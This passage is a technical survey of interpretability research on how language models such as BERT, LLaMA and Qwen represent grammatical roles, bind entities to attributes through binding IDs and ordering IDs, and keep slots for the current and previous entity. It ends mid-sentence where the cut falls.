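Languages also differ in which nouns they treat alike. English uses "she" in both "She arrived" and "She chased the dog", but "her" in "The dog chased her". In Basque, the noun for whoever arrives takes the same case ending as the noun for whoever is chased, and the noun for the chaser takes a different one. Linguists call such languages ergative. Hindi and Urdu follow this pattern only in some constructions. A model that handles both English and Basque therefore has no single ready-made category of "subject" to represent.

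### Graded subjecthood in multilingual BERT

Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Subjecthood*, used this difference to study multilingual BERT, a version of Google's BERT that covers about a hundred languages. For each of 24 languages and each layer, they trained a small classifier on the vectors of 1,012 subjects and 1,012 objects, all from transitive clauses like "The dog chased the lawyer". They then applied it to the subjects of intransitive verbs like "arrive".

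In layers 7 to 10, the classifiers distinguished transitive subjects from objects with over 90% accuracy for most languages. They also labeled most intransitive subjects as subjects, but less often in Basque, Hindi and Urdu than in other languages. Case endings alone could explain this difference, since a Basque intransitive subject has the same ending as the objects in the training set.

Transfer between languages is a better test. A classifier trained on one language and tested on another was right 82.6% of the time on average in layer 10, so the model represents the distinction in a similar way across languages. Classifiers trained on Basque, Hindi or Urdu were also more likely than the rest to label intransitive subjects in other languages as objects. This effect is modest and is based on only three languages. Classifiers trained on Finnish and Estonian, which are not ergative, were also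 relatively likely to label intransitive subjects in their own language as objects.

The classifiers' scores also varied among nouns with the same grammatical role:

- Subjects of passive verbs, which were absent from training, scored between ordinary subjects and objects.
- Animate nouns were about 16% more likely to count as subjects than inanimate ones.
- Nouns with a case ending typical of subjects were about 15% more likely to count as subjects.

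Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that the model represents subjecthood as a matter of degree. This agrees with linguists such as Bernard Comrie, who describe a typical subject as both the agent and the topic of its sentence.

But a graded score doesn't require a graded variable. Suppose the model has one mark for grammatical subjects and another for agents, each worth 1, and the classifier adds them. The subject of an active verb then scores 2, the subject of a passive verb scores 1, and an object scores 0. The training set couldn't separate the two marks because most transitive subjects are also agents. The study also didn't change any activations, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the information that the classifier decodes.

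### When word order matters

Readers can tell who did the chopping in "The chef chopped the onion" even without the word order. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, therefore looked at sentences whose words suggest the wrong roles, such as "The onion chopped the chef". They trained probes on BERT's and GPT-2's representations of ordinary English sentences, and called a noun typical of its role if a probe could predict the role from the word's initial vector, before the model added any context.

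The probes did well from the first layer on for typical nouns but became accurate only in the middle layers for untypical ones. Because typical nouns are so common, the average over all sentences hides this difference, and a researcher who saw only the average would conclude that BERT identifies the subject almost at once.

They also swapped the subject and object in real sentences, keeping the words the same. In the later layers, the probes classified both versions correctly. Approximate word order was not enough for this. When the researchers scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, new probes did no better than chance on atypical nouns.

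Because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, "The onion chopped the chef" and "The onion was chopped by the chef" have identical vectors at "onion". That vector can mark "onion" as the likely subject but can't show whether it is the agent. In a left-to-right model, information about the agent has to be at the verb or later.

### Comparing whole sentences

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared sentences that keep the roles but change the syntax with sentences that keep the syntax but change the roles. They wrote 94 active sentences in which either person could plausibly be the agent, and made four versions of each. The table shows the versions of "The lawyer saved the author", and how similar each one was to the original according to models and people.

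| Version | Roles | Syntax | Rank in the models | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | swapped | same | 1 (most similar) | low |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | same | different | 2 | high |
| The attorney rescued the writer | same | same | 3 | high |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | swapped | different | 4 | low |

The models were BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. The researchers represented each sentence by the vector at its full stop or, in BERT, at a marker that opens the text. All four models produced the same ranking in the last layer, and the main result held in other layers and when the researchers averaged over all tokens. Human raters scored sentence pairs from 1 to 100, and the analysis included 117 of the 120 raters. Their scores depended on the roles and hardly at all on the syntax.

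The similarity measure for the models was the cosine, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It can be low for two sentences with the same roles even if the roles are perfectly readable from the vectors. In the earlier example of Smolensky's binding method, "Alice saw Bob" was (2, 1, 3, −1) and "Bob saw Alice" was (2.2, −0.4, 2.6, 1.8). Here the two roles are agent and patient, and each vector has a fifth entry that is 3 for active sentences and −3 for passive ones.

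| Compared with "Alice saw Bob", (2, 1, 3, −1, 3) | Vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Bob saw Alice | (2.2, −0.4, 2.6, 1.8, 3) | 19/24 = 0.79 |
| Bob was seen by Alice | (2, 1, 3, −1, −3) | 6/24 = 0.25 |

The first four entries still correctly identify the agent in all three sentences. The wrong sentence has the higher cosine similarity because a single entry for syntax outweighs those four. Denning and colleagues' first experiment therefore shows that the vector does encode roles, but only in a small part of it.

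### Hidden units and attention heads

In their second experiment, Denning and colleagues looked for that small part. A classifier could identify the roles in simple actives and passives by combining the order of the nouns with the presence of "by", so they used 12 constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". Each construction had two versions with the roles swapped, and 50 sets of nouns and verbs gave 1,200 sentences.

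A linear classifier used the difference between two sentences' vectors to predict whether their roles were the same or opposite. It was trained on ten constructions and tested on the other two, for all 66 ways of choosing the two. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best layer, the fifth in GPT-2, averaged about 63%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which two constructions were tested. About 70% of people rated pairs with the same roles as more similar than pairs with opposite roles.

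Attention heads did better. For each of BERT's 144 heads, the researchers gave a classifier the attention weights between the nouns and the verb. The best head, head 5 in layer 11, reached 79% and did about as well when the two constructions were very different as when they were similar. In this head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient, and patients attended more to agents than agents did to patients. The pattern held in most constructions, whether the agent was the grammatical subject or followed "by".

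Denning and colleagues conclude that models can extract thematic roles but the roles only weakly influence hidden units. However, an attention head computes its weights only from the residual stream. If the head finds the agent in both active and passive sentences, the vectors at the verb and the nouns must together contain the information it needs. The contrast between attention heads and hidden units is therefore largely a contrast between the vectors at the words themselves and the vector at the single token that stood for the whole sentence. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that other tokens may carry the roles.

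The classifier may also have missed role information that was present. Suppose the activation along some direction is 1 when the man is the agent and −1 when the woman is. Two sentences with the same roles then differ by 0, and two with opposite roles differ by 2 or −2, depending on which sentence comes first. No single threshold separates 0 from both 2 and −2, so a linear classifier can fail on a clear signal unless the pairs are ordered so that the sign is always the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier for attention heads faced a similar problem and still reached 79%. Training a probe to predict which noun is the agent would avoid the problem.

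The experiments also can't show what current models do. The two larger models date from 2023 and have at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers excluded models with further training on human feedback. The experiments found no sign that roles became clearer in larger models within this range. The head's attention pattern is only correlational evidence, since no one switched the head off to see if the model then confused agents and patients.

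### What the full stop contains

Most causal work on subjects concerns whether the subject is singular or plural. For example, *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) uses patching to compare the attention heads behind agreement in different languages. Causal tests of which noun fills which role appear to be much rarer in recent models, although there are probably more than the few described below.

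McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied the full stop in seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B and the largest GPT-2. They trained a small transformer to reconstruct the sentence from that one vector. For sentences like "The captain helped the baker", it made no errors at any layer they tested, so the full stop must distinguish the captain from the baker. A formula of the same type as Smolensky's, with roles for subject, verb and object, could replace the model's vectors without introducing errors:

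vector ≈ W(captain ⊗ subject + helped ⊗ verb + baker ⊗ object) + b

Here W and b are constants that McCoy and colleagues fitted together with the vectors for words and roles.

Such sentences can't show which roles the model uses, because the subject is always the second word. In a more varied set that included passives and subordinate clauses, roles defined by position, such as "second from the left and fourth from the right", worked much better than syntactic ones. This was true even when the small transformer had to output the sentence's grammatical structure instead of its words. The full stop seems to mainly record word order, which would explain why Denning and colleagues found active and passive sentences so far apart there.

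In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) showed that linear probes can also recover the subject, verb and object from activations at the full stop in Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20b. They built probes for all three roles from one shared set of word vectors, and these probes did about as well as ones trained separately. This suggests that the representations of "actor" as subject and "actor" as object are related. But every sentence had the form "The actor will see the chef", so the subject was again both the agent and the second word.

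### Moving a word to another role

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether a model uses such roles, this time at every word. They asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b to rewrite sentences, for example from the past to the present tense. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" from the object to the subject without changing the input:

1. Fit the formula to the model's vectors at each layer. The vector at a word contains that word and all earlier ones, each bound to its role.
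2. Find every position whose vector should contain "polite".
3. At each of them, in every layer, subtract the vector for "polite" as the object's adjective and add the one for "polite" as the subject's adjective.
4. Let the model write its answer, which should now begin "The polite economists".

This kind of edit produced the predicted output 98% of the time. Moving a whole relative clause, which could also change a verb from singular to plural, did so 96% of the time. The average across 31 types of edit in language, arithmetic, logic and code was 90%.

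An edit might succeed merely by moving a word from one position to another. To check this, McCoy and colleagues compared two edits that both move an adjective from the fifth word to the eighth:

- "The dancer behind the **popular** tutor recognizes the librarian" → "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the **popular** librarian"
- "The dancer recognizes the **popular** tutor behind the librarian" → "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the **popular** librarian"

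With prepositional phrases like these, an edit succeeded at least 94% of the time in the sentence it was made for and at most 7% of the time in the other, so position alone can't explain the result. With relative clauses, edits made for the other sentence succeeded in up to 61% of cases, so position does play a part in some constructions.

McCoy and colleagues also fitted the formula without certain nouns in certain roles, such as "scientist" as the subject, and it still predicted the vectors for those combinations far better than chance. This is evidence that the first of the five tests is met, that a variable should work for any filler. If the model used a separate flag for each noun in each role, the formula would have no basis for predicting the combinations left out of the fit.

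However, the edits are less like setting one variable because they change many vectors in every layer at once. If the edited vectors closely match those the model would have computed for the other sentence, the output has to change. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the vector at the word, replacing the word still worked almost as well, but moving it to another role worked much less well, so the role is spread over the words that follow. The experiments also didn't test whether a new subject replaces the old one in the next sentence.

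### Separating the subject from the agent

The input sentences in these rewriting tasks were active, so "subject" could mean "agent" throughout. Zhang and McCoy included a passive in a patching experiment, with prompts like "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should continue with "linguist". Patching could change this answer to another profession, and a patch computed from the fitted formula had almost exactly the same effect as an ordinary one. But the linguist is both subject and agent of the first sentence, so the result doesn't show which role the model relies on.

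A similar ambiguity affects studies that only label a position "subject". *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines how a model learns the task about Mary and John from the previous section. Patching the repeated name, which researchers call the subject, changed the model's preference in opposite directions early and late in training. The paper notes that the patch replaces the whole vector, so the effect could come from the repetition or from the name itself. Patching "Eiffel Tower" in a factual prompt likewise changes both the name and any role it has.

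In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) looked for agents directly, using questions like "Who took a walk?" They trained four small models, with up to 57 million parameters outside the word vectors, on Wikipedia text. With the transformer layers frozen, the models scored 36 to 45 out of 100 at identifying the right words, compared with 24 to 26 for untrained models. Training all the weights on the task raised the scores to 45–66.

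They then removed neurons that seemed to respond to agents. This lowered the score on questions about agents by 2 to 3 points in the two smallest models, but raised it by 2 and 14 points in the two larger ones. GPT-2 and Pythia models showed the same shift from harm to benefit. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that larger models have redundant or interfering representations of the agent. This is hard to confirm because they removed the neurons before training the models on the questions, so the models could have compensated during training. The scores for agents were also low to begin with, at most 13 points.

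A direct test would fit a direction for the agent on active sentences, then swap along it in passive ones. If the base is "The tigers were punched by the panther" and the source is a sentence about a lion, the swap should make the model answer that the lion threw the punch. The model should still describe the tigers as the victims and use a plural verb for them. If the swap replaced the tigers, the direction would encode the grammatical subject or the first noun.

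## How models mark which attribute belongs to which entity

Given "Ann loves pie. Bob loves jam.", a model should answer "jam" when asked what Bob loves. As with Alice's and Bob's heights earlier, the model has to detect the words and also pair Bob with jam. This pairing is new in each text, so the model can't have stored it in its weights the way it can store the location of the Eiffel Tower.

A model could bind "Bob" to "jam" by copying "Bob" into the vector at "jam". Or it could give both words a matching mark and look for the match when it is asked a question. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) found evidence that models mostly use matching marks.

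### Binding ID vectors

In Feng and Steinhardt's account, the activation at a word is a sum of two vectors, one for its content and one for its tag:

activation at entity k = f_E(entity) + b_E(k)

activation at attribute k = f_A(attribute) + b_A(k)

Here k numbers the pairs, starting from 0. The vectors b are the tags, which Feng and Steinhardt call binding ID vectors. The tag for a name and the tag for its food can differ, as long as later layers can match b_E(1) with b_A(1).

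To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose they are identical and have two entries.

| | Ann | pie | Bob | jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

An attention head can retrieve what Bob loves by taking the dot product of Bob's tag with each food's tag. This gives 0 for pie and 1 for jam, so the head retrieves jam. If we swap the tags of the two foods, the head retrieves pie instead, although the vector at "pie" still represents pie. If we then also swap the tags of the two names, Bob and jam both have the tag (1, 0), and the head retrieves jam again.

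### Swapping activations and exchanging tags

Feng and Steinhardt tested these predictions mainly on LLaMA-30b, an older Meta model. They gave the model texts in which two people lived in the capitals of two countries, such as Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked it to name the city where one of them lived.

The first experiment replaced the activations at one country's name, in every layer, with those from the same position in another text. The model then gave the new country's capital for the person paired with the original country, and its answer for the other person did not change. The account predicts this result, because the new country has the same tag as the one it replaced.

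Exchanging only the tags is harder, since no one can observe a tag separately from the word's content. But Feng and Steinhardt isolated the difference between two tags by subtracting the first country's mean activation from the second's, using 500 samples. The countries varied between texts, so their content averaged out and left the tag difference, b_A(1) − b_A(0). Adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's exchanges their tags.

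The table shows how often the model's answer still matched the original text, in percent. Chance is 50%, because the score compares only the two relevant answers.

| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Between the countries | 0 | 3 |
| Between the people | 0 | 1 |
| Between both | 97 | 99 |

The model consistently gave the other person's city, so accuracy fell to almost zero instead of 50%. This and the recovery in the last row are hard to explain as just damage to the activations. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and accuracy stayed at 97% or higher.

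Exchanging the tags also affected longer chains of reasoning. A harder task for LLaMA-65b added what color the resident of each city liked, so the model had to go from the person to the country, then to its capital, and then to the color. It answered 73–79% of these questions correctly. Exchanging one set of tags reduced this to 24–28%, about what one would expect if nearly all its answers had switched, and exchanging both sets restored it to 71–77%.

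### A space of tags

The model can use tags other than the ones it would have produced. In LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt made the tags of both pairs equal, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added various combinations of two tag differences, some with negative coefficients. Accuracy recovered whenever the tags were far enough apart and stayed near 50% when they were close. The tags therefore seem to come from a continuous subspace in which distance determines how well the model can tell them apart.

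Tags from one task also worked in another. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between the tags with differences from the same task or another one. Accuracy was 88% with tags from the same task, 87% with tags from texts that listed all the people before the countries, 80% with tags from texts about favorite foods, and 71% with tags from texts about colored shapes. Random vectors gave 31%, close to the 33% expected by chance. Tags from short biographies gave only 47%, probably because those attributes were whole sentences and a single tag position could not cover them.

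In the LLaMA and Pythia families, exchanging tags worked better in larger models. But models don't always use tags to bind. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13b, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, multiple-choice options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". They copied the activations at the end of each option word and the space after it from a text with the two labels exchanged, and this changed almost all the answers. It would have changed none if those activations held only the word's content and a tag. In this task, the activations at the option included the label itself, much as if those at "jam" included "Bob".

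### First, second, third

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, asked what distinguishes one tag from another. They used texts that put seven objects in seven boxes, followed by a question about one of the boxes. They then computed the principal components of the activations at the box's letter in the question. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the first component increased with the box's place in the list, regardless of its letter. Dai and colleagues call this quantity the *ordering ID*.

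They then changed it. In one text, the coffee was in Box Z, and six other boxes held a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat, in that order. The question was what Box Z contained.

| Steps added along the direction | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The third step should have produced "coat", but the model repeated "map". Dai and colleagues say such errors occur because each place in the list covers a range of values along the direction, so a step of fixed size can stay within one range or skip the next. Across six sets of texts, adding three steps most often produced the object three places further on. The researchers multiplied the change by 3, which may push some activations beyond their usual range, but moving activations by the average difference between two places in the list gave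 similar results.

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) extended this to texts that give several facts about each entity, such as where each person was born and where they live now. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the activations at the attributes formed a grid, with one direction for the entity's place in the text and another for the relation's place. Suppose a question gives Sean's birthplace as an example and asks for the matching fact about Jose. Shifting the example's activation one step along the relation direction should make the model favor the city where Jose lives over the city where he was born. Such shifts lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the predicted answer.

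### Is a tag a name or a position?

A tag could encode how many tokens come before a word, the word's rank in a list, or an arbitrary name for the pair, like a symbol in algebra. Experiments give good evidence that it doesn't encode the number of tokens. LLaMA encodes position by rotating queries and keys, so Feng and Steinhardt could change an activation's apparent position without changing the activation itself. Swapping the apparent positions of the two people had almost no effect, and swapping the countries' positions had only a small effect. Dai and colleagues put filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, which moves every later word but keeps the order the same. The value along their direction was almost uncorrelated with the length of the filler and highly correlated with the order.

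It is harder to tell whether models mark a pair by its rank or by an arbitrary name. Both studies mainly used texts that list entities and their attributes in the same order, so "second in the list" and "pair B" would have the same effects. Dai and colleagues also tested sentences that mention objects and boxes without relating them, such as "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The ordering IDs of the first object and the first box matched almost as well as when the text did relate them, so the direction records order even when there is nothing to bind.

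The model may be best described as using an entity's rank as its name, much as a cloakroom uses numbered tickets. The numbers follow the order of arrival, but the attendant returns a coat by matching two tickets. This would explain why Feng and Steinhardt could substitute other tags as long as they were far enough apart. Unlike printed numbers, neighboring ranks can be hard to distinguish, which matters more as the list gets longer.

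### When the list gets long

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that models combine retrieval by rank with two other methods. The example below separates all three. The model reads each list of four people with their favorite food or drink, then answers a question about one person.

| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
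| Third | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

Just before the model retrieves the answer, the vector at the last token must contain something that identifies the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched this vector from the model's run on the second text into its run on the original text. The result depends on what the vector contains.

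- In *positional* retrieval, it contains the rank of the pair. Ann is second in the second text, so the model answers with the second item in the original, "jam".
- In *lexical* retrieval, it contains the name in the question. The model looks up Ann in the original and answers "ale".
- In *reflexive* retrieval, it contains a pointer to the answer word itself. The model finds "pie" in the original and answers "pie".

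If the patch did nothing, the answer would still be "tea".

With 20 groups of entities, Gemma-2-2b-it relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. In the middle of the list, position accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the answers that none of the three methods predicted came from nearby groups, as one would expect if the positions were blurred. The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

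Lexical retrieval works best when the answer comes last in its group. Attention can copy "Ann" into the vector at "ale", so a later search for "Ann" can find the drink. This fails for the question "Who loves ale?" because the vector at "Ann" cannot contain a later word. Instead, the model stores a pointer to "Ann" at "ale". The "ale" in the question retrieves this pointer, and the last token uses it to find "Ann".

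Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this route by blocking attention. When the answer came first in its group, blocking attention from the question's "ale" to the earlier "ale" and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came later, accuracy was still 90% after they blocked attention from the question word to every entity in the list.

A control experiment indicated that the patched vector in the reflexive result contained a pointer to the answer "pie" rather than the word itself, which would have been a simpler explanation. The experiment changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the original text. The model did not answer "cod" after the patch, as it would have if the vector had contained the word, because the original text had no "cod" for the pointer to refer to. Patching one layer later did produce "cod", because by then the model had retrieved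 the word.

They combined the three methods in a formula that gives each group i in the list a score:

Y(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval select. N is a bell curve centered on p, whose width σ depends on p, and each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside is true and 0 otherwise. Positional retrieval therefore favors p and nearby groups, while the other two methods each favor exactly one group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the weights and widths to Gemma-2-2b-it's answers and found that the curve was widest when p was in the middle of the list.

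The full formula's predicted probabilities scored 0.95 on average for similarity to the model's, on a scale where 1 means identical. A version that used only position, with no spread to neighboring groups, scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. A version with all three methods but no spread scored 0.85. These scores are for probabilities averaged over many texts, so 0.95 does not mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

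In ordinary text, all three methods point to the same group, and the model answered consistently well when they agreed. But with 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, lexical retrieval weakened, and positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

Models differ greatly in how many entity-attribute pairs they can handle. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many pairs it took for recall to fall halfway from its level with one pair to chance. Among 29 open models of up to 12 billion parameters, the number ranged from 3 to at least 24. It stayed between 3 and 6 in Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, so size alone does not determine this capacity.

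### Recognizing an entity under another name

A tag on the first mention of a person is useful only if the model links later mentions to the same person. In the experiments above, the question repeated the exact name. But a text may refer to Barack Obama as "Obama" in one sentence and "the former president" in another, and "Obama" can also mean Michelle Obama.

In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested whether mentions of the same entity have similar activations in five models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2 13B. They scored how well each entity's mentions formed their own cluster, with 1 being perfect. The models scored 0.8–0.9 for ambiguous names and 0.66–0.8 for entities with several names. The clustering depended on context. In Llama-2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at the word vectors, which carry no context, to 0.87 in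 layer 8, where mentions of the country Georgia had separated from mentions of the US state.

Twenty dimensions were enough for these scores, but Sakata and colleagues chose those dimensions using the entities' labels, so this shows only that identity is decodable. They also found that Llama-2 7B completed sentences about an organization less consistently when its names differed more from each other. On average, the most common answer made up 71% of answers when an organization's names were similar and 39% when they were very different. Confused representations could cause this, but the model may also have learned less about some of the names.

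These clusters reflect what a model learned in training about well-known entities, but a tag has to work for someone who appears only in the current text, such as Ann. Sakata and colleagues did not test whether "the former president" receives the same tag as an earlier mention of "Obama".

### Why a tag is more like an address

A tag is closer to an address than to a value, which would be part of what the model represents about the word. Exchanging the tags of pie and jam changes which food the model finds when it looks up Bob, but doesn't change what it represents about either food.

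Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, tested whether one group of attention heads in Gemma2-9B transfers where to look or which object is there. In one text, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and then the boxes swap contents. They took the heads' attention pattern from a second text and patched it into the first. When the second text required looking in the other place, the logit of "rabbit", the object in that place in the first text, rose by 6.79. When the second text had different objects but required looking in the same place, the logit of its answer, "egg", rose by only 0.26. These heads therefore transfer where to look and hardly any information about the object there.

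Tags do well on several of the five tests for a variable. Later layers read them, swapping them has the same effect as reassigning a variable, and they work with many different names and countries. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses a stricter check, estimating the tags on half of the entities and testing them on the other half. It also studies when these mechanisms appear in training.

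The fifth test, replacement of the old value, is more difficult. After the boxes swap contents, a program would normally update what each box holds. Oh and Demberg found that information about the sock still reached the answer directly from its original mention, without passing through an updated representation of Box R. They conclude that the model leaves the original pairs in its activations and gets the correct answer by redirecting the lookup from R's tag to S's when the question is asked. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) likewise concludes that models work out a box's contents when needed instead of updating every box as they read.

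A tag also doesn't show whether Ann is the subject of the current sentence, since Ann can keep the same tag while the subject changes. A variable for the subject could hold Ann's tag, or it could hold a description of Ann in a slot reserved for the current entity. *Slot Machines* (2026) investigates the second arrangement with probes.

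## The entity being described now and the one before it

When a story moves from Alice to Bob, the vectors at Bob's words could represent only Bob, with later layers attending to Alice's words when information about her is needed. They could also represent both people, if the two descriptions stay separate. *Slot Machines*, by Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey, found that models represent both people, but use the description of the earlier person in these vectors to answer only some questions.

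### A probe with several slots

Bogdan and Lindsey made 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters for a story. Each character has one of 15 traits, such as calm, brave or organized, and a four-sentence description that implies the trait. They ran the prompts through Qwen3-32B and recorded the residual stream in layer 45 of 64 at the period ending each sentence, which gave 32 vectors per prompt.

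At each period, the probe has to identify the trait of every character introduced so far. An ordinary linear probe would read "calm" along the same direction for everyone, so it couldn't tell whether Alice or Bob was the calm one. The *multi-slot probe* instead has K linear classifiers, called slots, that all characters share, and each character has a router that chooses among them. The probe processes the vector h at a period in three steps.

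1. The router for character e gives each slot a weight: a(e) = softmax(R(e) · h).
2. Each slot k gives a score to each of the 15 traits: z(k) = W(k) · h.
3. The probe mixes the scores and turns them into probabilities for character e: p(e) = softmax(a(e,1)·z(1) + … + a(e,K)·z(K)).

Training adjusts all the matrices W and R together to make the correct traits probable. Nothing tells the probe what each slot is for.

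Suppose there are only two slots and two traits, and that Alice is calm and Bob is brave. At one of Bob's periods, slot 1 scores "calm" at 0 and "brave" at 4, while slot 2 scores "calm" at 4 and "brave" at 0.

| Router | Weights on slots 1 and 2 | Mixed score for "calm" | Mixed score for "brave" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.6 | brave, 96% |
| Alice's | 0.1, 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.4 | calm, 96% |

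The same vector yields both traits because the routers read it through different slots.

With four slots, the real probe was almost perfect for the character whose description contained the period and accurate for the character just before. It did much worse for characters further back, except for the first one in the list. One slot specialized in whichever character the text was describing, so each character's router selected it at the periods in that character's description. Another specialized in the previous character. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot.

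Overall accuracy was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two, 54.2% with three and 56.3% with four. A probe that read only the current character perfectly and guessed the rest would score about 27%, and one that also read the previous character perfectly would score about 46%. The first two slots therefore account for most of what the probe could recover. A second slot made a similar difference in Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

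The weights of the two slots were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of .11, so "the current character is calm" and "the previous character is calm" lie along different directions. Bogdan and Lindsey also compared which traits have similar weights within each slot, and these patterns correlated at only .34 between the two slots.

Smolensky's binding method would predict a much higher correlation. If the model multiplied one set of trait vectors by a "current" vector and a "previous" vector, calm and patient would be equally similar in both slots, and the patterns would correlate perfectly. The low correlation suggests that the model changes the description when copying it. But a classifier's weights also depend on noise and on what best separates the traits, so the result doesn't rule out a shared set of trait vectors.

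### Slots that follow the turn

Bogdan and Lindsey repeated the analysis on conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, and found the same two slots. During an assistant turn, the current-entity slot held the assistant's character and the prior-entity slot held the one the user had just described. In the next turn, the user's new character took the current-entity slot and the assistant's character moved to the prior-entity slot.

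Another slot held older characters introduced by the current speaker, so it held the assistant's characters in assistant turns and the user's in user turns. The model therefore had no slot reserved for "the user's character". The speakers' descriptions of themselves, which began with "Me:", used the same slots as descriptions of anyone else. The additional slots differed between Qwen and Llama, and Qwen3-0.6B had only the current and prior slots.

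Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found a similar arrangement for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The directions for the present speaker's emotion were nearly perpendicular to those for the other speaker's. Both sets stayed much the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and they carried over to dialogues between two people with generic names. Here the internal structure of the two sets did match, in that emotions that were similar in one were also similar in the other, as Smolensky's method predicts. Sofroniew and colleagues used average activations instead of classifier weights, which may explain part of the difference. Neither study rules out separate, fixed marks for the user and the assistant.

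### Four questions about a list of people

Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether Qwen3-32B uses the prior-entity slot by asking it four kinds of question, with 200 prompts for each. The prompts listed six people in short sentences, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave."

Bogdan and Lindsey asked a model who came after Alice in a list where Bob follows Alice and David follows Carol. The correct answer is Bob, but if Alice and Carol trade places, it is David. They copied the activations at Bob's and David's sentences from the swapped list into the original. The wording of those sentences is the same in both lists, but the copied activations at David's sentence carried the information that the previous person was Alice. This shifted the model's answer from Bob toward David. Patching the attention keys had more effect than patching the values, which suggests that attention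 selects the sentence whose key indicates that the previous person was Alice.

**Do any neighbors have opposite traits?** Here patching would be misleading. If the vector at "cool" came from a text in which Alice was uncool, it might already contain the conclusion that Alice and Bob conflict. Bogdan and Lindsey used steering instead. For each trait, they averaged the activations at the next person's trait word over 1,000 lists. At "cool", they then added

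0.1 × [v(previous person is uncool) − v(previous person is tall)]

Adding the vector made the model more likely to report a conflict, and subtracting it made the model less likely to do so. Changing the input to the MLPs produced this effect, but changing the keys and values did not. The MLPs at Bob's words evidently compare the two people before any question about conflict reaches the final word.

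The model was asked "Is anyone tall?" about two versions of a text, one in which Alice is tall and another in which Alice is funny and nobody is tall. Copying the activations from Alice's sentence in the first version into the second pushed the answer toward "yes". Copying those from Bob's sentence had almost no effect, even though a probe could decode from them that the previous person was tall.

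This time Alice's and Carol's traits were swapped, and the model was asked who the tall one was. Patching activations in the sentences describing them changed the name the model gave, but patching activations in the sentences that followed did not.

| Question | Change at the person's own words | Change at the next person's words |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | shifts the answer | shifts the answer |
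| Do neighbors have opposite traits? | no clear effect | shifts the answer |
| Is anyone tall? | shifts the answer | almost no effect |
| Who is the tall one? | shifts the answer | no effect |

The result for "Is anyone tall?" is the most convincing evidence that the model ignores the copy. One tall person is enough for a "yes", so the model only had to find "tall" on Bob's words. When it had to name the tall person, Alice's unpatched words still marked her as tall, and they could have outweighed the copy.

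The experiment on who came after Alice provides less evidence about the slot that the probe found, because its result depended on the previous person's *name*, whereas the probe had learned to decode traits. Only the experiment on opposite traits changed the trait information by itself.

### Two bindings on one word

The limits of the prior-entity slot may matter for sentences that give two people the same object. Bogdan and Lindsey used texts like this:

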